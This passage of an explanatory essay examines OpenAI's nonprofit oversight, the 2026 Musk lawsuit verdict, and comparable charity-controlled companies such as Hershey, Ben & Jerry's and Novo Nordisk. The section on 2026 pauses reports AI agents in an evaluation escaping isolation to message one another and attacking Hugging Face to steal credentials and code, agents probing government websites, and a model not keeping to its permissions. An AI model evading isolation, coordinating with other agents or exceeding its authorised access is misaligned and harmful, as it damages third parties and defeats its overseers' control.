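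The dismissal of a chief executive for lack of candour could fall into either category. WilmerHale concluded that the 2023 board had not acted out of concern about product safety, which suggests that shareholders' interests would now count. The directors could reply that they can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which category would apply.

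Members of a Foundation committee are available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the company are available every quarter. Future directors who distrusted a chief executive could therefore explain their reasons in confidence to an official who already knew the organisation. The 2023 directors could also have approached the attorneys general, but they would have had to do so in the middle of a crisis, without an established relationship.

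The new terms would not help with the threat that defeated the old board, because employees do not need the Foundation's consent to resign.

### Who halted OpenAI's work in 2026

Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models." He said it had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the nonprofit can restrain the company, but its value is limited because he was a witness in a trial about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and the public does not know when or why the delays happened.

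A more serious test came that summer, when OpenAI was running a security evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI did not realise for a week that its own models were responsible.

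Not For Private Gain lists several warnings that preceded the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. The campaigners could not find out whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about these events. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to help them supervise the company. A committee with the power to halt releases can miss a danger that arises during testing, before anyone proposes a release.

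OpenAI then slowed its own work several times:

- In August 2026 it paused some training and evaluation as Astra, then unreleased, approached what it calls a "critical" level of ability in cyber operations. It gave that assessment and the Hugging Face attack as its reasons for adding safeguards and slowing training. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.
- In September it paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported that this followed incidents in which its agents had probed US government websites.
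- Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it had permission to do, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

The public accounts attribute these decisions to OpenAI but don't identify who made them. The committee may have asked for some of the pauses, or Altman and his managers may have decided on all of them. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, a narrower task than ordering a halt.

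These pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a setback for safety, but weak evidence that the Foundation can make it do so. A company with no charity above it might also have paused, because OpenAI had other reasons to stop. It had just attacked another business by accident, it could face penalties under California law for breaking its published safety commitments, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

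OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work and later resumed it, which shows that a halt need not lead to collapse.

OpenAI has not updated its written rules to match the new structure. Its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power to demand safeguards. OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, but it classified Astra as critical without doing so and had to work out the safeguards as it went along. Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that the framework was not serving its purpose. A more charitable reading is that OpenAI recognised the gap and slowed down while filling it, but a committee has more authority when it can point to a rule written in advance.

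### What Musk claimed

Musk first sued in February 2024, withdrew the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August. At trial his two main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, which the recipient must respect. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, argued that Altman and Brockman had accepted the money for a nonprofit serving humanity, then moved its staff and technology into a business that made them rich. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

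The trial in Oakland began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk told jurors the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". Musk's lawyers used testimony about Altman's dismissal to question Altman's honesty and commitment to the mission. They also read from a journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

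OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would always remain a nonprofit. They said he had supported creating a for-profit arm, had wanted to control it, and had sued only after starting a competitor, xAI. One of them, Sarah Eddy, argued that he had donated without conditions and so did "not have a charitable trust to enforce", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

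Musk wanted the court to send up to $150 billion to the Foundation, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and dismantle the for-profit business. Dismantling the business for the sake of the mission was close to the idea that had shocked people when Toner raised it, though a court could have wound the business up in an orderly way and kept its assets for the charity.

### What the verdict decided

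The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Musk filed his federal case on 5 August 2024, so whether the main claim was filed in time depended roughly on whether he had known of the alleged breach before August 2021.

Musk said he did not recognise the alleged breach until 2022, when he heard that Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion and concluded that it must expect a large return. His lawyers argued that the breach was not complete until that deal went through in 2023 and removed the caps on profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. Because the two sides disagreed about the facts, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to decide before the trial whether Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached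 Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge made the final decision. She accepted the verdict the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and dismissed both claims, along with the claim against Microsoft.

The jurors answered the questions about time and, following the instructions on the form, went no further. They did not decide:

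- whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust;
- whether OpenAI, Altman or Brockman had broken one;
- whether Microsoft had helped them to;
- whether OpenAI's structure, before or after 2025, serves its mission.

William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one". He was right in that the jurors did not believe Musk's account of when he understood what was happening. But his claim that the jury had found OpenAI to be a mission-driven organisation went further than the verdict. He also told The American Lawyer (2026) that Musk had no standing to turn the case into a referendum on OpenAI's mission. If he is correct, the question of OpenAI's mission remains open for someone else to raise.

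The case shows how hard it can be to enforce a mission in court. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages, several of which it announced publicly. A donor who sued in 2019 would have faced a small company with an enormous profit cap and a board that still controlled everything, and would have struggled to show that humanity had lost anything. By the time the harm was easier to argue, the deadline for suing had passed. An attorney general is in a better position because the office's supervision is ongoing. California's attorney general expressly kept all its rights when it signed the agreement with OpenAI.

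### The state of the appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the result set a precedent "to loot charities", the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported. The appeal would be difficult because appeals courts mostly correct errors of law and rarely overturn a finding about what somebody knew and when. The judge said in court that she "was prepared to dismiss on the spot" because of the evidence for the finding, according to DW.

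Musk also faced a procedural obstacle to appealing, because the trial had covered only part of his lawsuit and a party normally cannot appeal until the court has finished with all of it. On 19 May his lawyers asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a law firm's account of the case from the second half of 2026, reports that she had not done so and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. At the end of November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. As far as public accounts show, no appeals court was considering the mission claims going into December 2026.

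The rest of the lawsuit concerns competition. Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted rivals' access to investors, technology and computing power, and OpenAI has counterclaims. In June the judge expressed doubts about the competition claims, given how fiercely AI companies compete. MLex (2026) reported that in July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior judge from Alabama, to mediate everything that had not reached final judgment. A settlement could end the dispute without a court ruling on the mission.

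Two other cases are easy to confuse with this one, but neither is about the charity. Musk's companies have an antitrust suit against OpenAI in Texas, with a trial due in March 2027. xAI is also appealing the dismissal of its claim that OpenAI stole trade secrets, according to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

### One of the largest nonprofits in the world

Altman defends the outcome by saying that it has produced one of the largest nonprofits in the world, and Jennings used almost the same words when she approved the restructuring. The argument is a serious one. The Foundation's stake is worth more than a thousand times the cash that donors gave OpenAI. The Foundation has also pledged $25 billion for health and AI safety, and any cures it helps to produce will benefit patients regardless of how it got its shares.

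Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared the result to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the Foundation still appoints the for-profit company's directors. But it does illustrate how a charity can be very rich and still have received less than it was due, or have lost control of what it was set up to look after.

Whether the Foundation received less in the restructuring depends on how much profit OpenAI makes. Under the 2023 terms that Musk's lawyers described, the nonprofit would get 2 percent of profits until outside investors had collected $261 billion. If it then received everything else, as OpenAI's original explanation of the caps implied, its total after that point would have been *T* − 261, where *T* is OpenAI's total profits in billions of dollars. A 26 percent stake pays 0.26*T*, which is less than the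 old structure would have paid if *T* exceeds about 353.

| Total profits ever paid out (invented) | Nonprofit's share under the 2023 terms | Foundation's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $353 billion | $92 billion | $92 billion |
| $1 trillion | $739 billion | $260 billion |

The Foundation does better under the new structure if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but much worse if it becomes the most valuable business in history. The profit cap was meant for the second case. The restructuring gave up most of the public's claim to that wealth in exchange for a larger share of more ordinary gains.

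The calculation is rough because it ignores when the money would arrive, any right the Foundation has to further shares, and later sales of stock that would shrink its percentage. It also treats the old cap as fixed, although Microsoft's part was due to rise by 20 percent a year, doubling in about four years. That increase would have delayed any payment of the excess to the nonprofit, perhaps for a very long time. Someone who doubts that the excess would ever have arrived has good reason to prefer the 26 percent.

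The critics also complain that the Foundation spends too slowly. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is less than 1 percent of its stake, whereas American law would require a private foundation to spend about 5 percent, as Not For Private Gain noted. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and if he believes that, there is little reason to save the money. But the Foundation made its first full-time hires only that March, and a new charity that tried to give away $10 billion in its first year would probably waste a lot of it.

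The larger objection is to how Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation's purpose at the trial. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But under the terms OpenAI signed, the Foundation's committee makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Grants are a useful way to spend $200 billion, but the committee needs well-informed members with their own staff, which would cost a tiny fraction of the first year's grants.

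## Other boards that set a mission against a business

Altman may have returned quickly because of his popularity, the board's poor planning or luck, and one case isn't enough to tell which. Other bodies with a social purpose have also had power over a business, and three of them fought over it in public: a school in Pennsylvania, the independent board of an ice cream maker and a Danish foundation.

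### The school that tried to sell a chocolate company

Milton Hershey and his wife founded a school for orphans in Pennsylvania in 1909. In 1918 he gave its trust most of his fortune, including control of his chocolate company. By 2002 the trust held 77 percent of the votes in Hershey Foods, according to the trial judge's findings attached to the appeals court opinion *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002). It owned only about a third of the company's equity (Education Week, 2002).

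That July the trustees announced that they might sell, citing a fiduciary duty to diversify because more than half of the trust's money was in one company. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for Hershey Foods, according to Fortune (2016), and the trust's third would have come to roughly $4 billion. The trustees were treating the company as a means to the school's purpose, much as Toner treated OpenAI's company, but their case was easier to make because the school would have carried on with a safer source of income.

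Former pupils, employees and residents of the town of Hershey objected, as did Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who feared what the Associated Press called "a devastating loss of jobs and tax base" (Levy, *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*). Fisher asked the local Orphans' Court, which supervises charitable trusts, to make any sale conditional on its approval. On 4 September Judge Warren Morgan barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale until he had looked into it.

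Morgan doubted that the school needed the sale. In 1999 the trust's officers had told him that it had more than enough income to run the school permanently. Pennsylvania did not require older trusts to diversify, and nobody had explained why the trustees couldn't sell some shares and keep control. He also held that an attorney general must protect the wider public as well as a charity's named beneficiaries. A former chief executive of Hershey Foods had testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs, and Morgan thought a completed sale would be extremely hard to undo.

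The appeals court upheld his order because it could not say that he had no reasonable grounds. One judge, Pellegrini, dissented. He pointed out that the trust deed gave investment decisions to the trustees and argued that the attorney general was not a co-trustee who could join in making them. Most legal experts following the case had expected the trustees to win the appeal, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Injunction Contested*. The trustees settled out of court and voted against selling, Komoroski writes, so no court ever decided whether Fisher was right.

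The company and the town won, but it is doubtful that the school did. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the possible sale and fell to $65 when the trustees dropped it, according to Sitkoff and Klick's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, of which the school's share would have been around $900 million. They also pointed out that Fisher was running for governor. The town's residents could vote for him, unlike the children the school would teach in later decades.

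Morgan's best answer was that Milton Hershey had cared about both his community and the children. Hershey did care about both, and he also paid for the town's hospital and theatre, but he wrote the trust deed to endow a school.

### The ice cream board that could not keep its seats

Unilever, a British consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. The Vermont ice cream maker was known for its political campaigns, and Unilever agreed to leave "primary responsibility" for Ben & Jerry's social mission with an independent board. Under the merger agreement, the independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors asked it to. Unilever has argued that it kept responsibility for financial and operational decisions, according to Just Food.

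Ben & Jerry's independent directors had a contract, while OpenAI's directors had legal control of the whole business. A former chief counsel of Unilever thought the contract would last, saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The directors' lawyers quote him in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

The agreement worked for about two decades, until the mission became expensive for Unilever. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Several American state pension funds sold Unilever holdings or did less business with the company, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli rights to the brand without the independent board's consent. The directors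 sued, and Unilever settled that December, promising to respect their authority.

The settlement did not last. The directors say Unilever blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and a post criticising Donald Trump. They also say an executive told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, "You need to fix your board," and threatened to fire him if he didn't. Unilever denies censoring anyone and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily.

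In December 2025 Unilever split off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days Magnum introduced a new code of conduct for Ben & Jerry's directors and a nine-year limit on their service, which counted the years they had already served. Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January 2026, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever. The agreement still prohibited Magnum from removing independent directors on its own initiative. Magnum argues that it lawfully changed the rules on who could serve.

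In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, ruled that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. He let them challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The directors had argued that this reading would make their rights depend on their owner policing itself. They seem to be right in practice, since Magnum is unlikely to have Ben & Jerry's sue its own parent.

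A few days later the company named three new directors and signalled that it would replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity it funds. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that Magnum had appointed the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

In a court filing that September, Magnum accused the board's former chair, Anuradha Mittal, of abusive behaviour, of appointing friends as directors and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers called this a campaign of intimidation, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. No court has tested the accusations, but if they are true, this board, like OpenAI's, needed oversight from a higher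 authority.

The independent directors had little to bargain with besides the contract and public sympathy. Unlike OpenAI's staff, the people who make the ice cream could not have taken the business elsewhere, because Magnum owns the brand. Cohen wants to buy it back, but Magnum has repeatedly refused to sell, according to RetailDetail's *Rechter verwerpt meeste klachten Ben & Jerry’s tegen Unilever*.

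### The foundation that replaced a drug company's board

A charitable foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In 2025 the company replaced its chief executive to revive Wegovy's sales, and its board and the Novo Nordisk Foundation then disagreed about who should sit on the board. The directors wanted to add a few people with new skills, but the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according to a 21 October statement by the chair, Helge Lund (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

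Lund said the board had taken account of the Foundation's "control of the majority of votes" and would call a shareholders' meeting. Seven of the twelve directors, including Lund, would not stand for election. On 14 November shareholders elected the Foundation's candidates (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had prepared for the change much better than OpenAI's directors had. The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive for 16 years and chaired the Foundation. The employee-elected directors stayed on the board, and the new chief executive kept his job. Nobody offered the company's 78,400 employees jobs elsewhere, and they could not have taken its medicines with them if they had left.

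The Foundation's success shows that a charity can get its way when it has the votes, but not what would happen if it asked shareholders to give something up. In their public statements, neither side claimed that patients or research were at stake, and the Foundation seems to have wanted a better-run business, which most investors want too. Sørensen told investors that he expected to be chair for two to three years and that this was "not at all" the kind of governance the Foundation wanted in future, according to BioSpace.

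### Comparing the leverage

| Case | Formal power | Who resisted | Their leverage | Could the key assets leave? | Did an official step in? | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The nonprofit's directors | Altman, staff, Microsoft | Staff could resign together | Yes, within days | No | Altman, with some concessions |
| Hershey, 2002 | The school's trustees | Town, employees, attorney general | A court order | Only if the trustees sold | Yes, against the trustees | The town and the attorney general |
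| Ben & Jerry's, 2021–26 | Independent directors over the mission, the owner over the rest | Unilever, then Magnum | Ownership of the company and its brand | No | No, apart from judges | Magnum, so far |
| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | The Foundation, through its votes | The sitting directors | Very little | No | No | The Foundation |

OpenAI's most valuable asset was its staff, who had an offer from Microsoft. In the other three cases the value was mostly in brands, factories and medicines, which stay with whoever owns them. Such assets strengthen the owner's position, whether or not the owner is defending the mission. They helped the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which owned its company, but also helped Magnum against a board that owned nothing.

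OpenAI's directors controlled the company but could not stop its staff from leaving. This suggests that an AI company is unusually hard for a charity to control, at least while a few hundred researchers matter more to the company than its computers and existing models. A charity could reduce the problem by owning more of what the staff need, such as the computers.

The public official mattered most in the Hershey case, partly because selling a company takes time. Fisher obtained his order 41 days after the trustees' announcement, before they had signed anything. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors faced resignations rather than a sale, so a judge had nothing comparable to block. The attorneys general won their conditions only in 2025, when there was a restructuring they could delay.

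But Fisher used his power to keep a company intact, against trustees who said they were protecting the charity. California's attorney general is also elected by one state's voters, some of whom work for AI companies. If OpenAI's directors had decided to wind the company down for humanity's sake, an attorney general might have gone to court to stop them, and the Hershey case suggests that this could have at least delayed them.

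### How far the cases support a pattern

One simple explanation that fits all four disputes is that a body with a mission gets its way only if it has a majority of the votes, its company's assets cannot leave, and no official opposes it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation met all three conditions. OpenAI's assets could leave, an official opposed Hershey's trustees, and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lacked the votes.

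The fit is less impressive than it looks, because three conditions that can each be present or absent make eight combinations, and the disputes cover only four. The disputes also fit a much simpler explanation, that boards lose when their decision hurts somebody powerful. Seven directors lost their seats because of the Foundation's choice, whereas the other decisions threatened a town's jobs, a multinational's sales and investors, and the shares of nearly everyone at OpenAI. If this explanation is right, the Foundation would also have struggled to make Novo Nordisk give up a profitable drug.

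The selection of cases is a problem too, since all of them made the news because somebody fought back in public. Few people hear about it when a foundation quietly tells a company to drop a product and the company does so, or when a board gives up on its mission without a fight. The cases therefore can't show how often missions prevail. They also span two countries and more than two decades, and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could still win part of their lawsuit.

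The cases are more useful as counterexamples. Hershey's trustees had 77 percent of the votes and legal experts on their side but still did not impose their decision, so legal control of a company is not always enough for a charity to get its way. Novo Nordisk shows that charities do not always lose to business. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find decisions at foundation-controlled companies that cost investors or employees a lot of money, including decisions that newspapers never reported.
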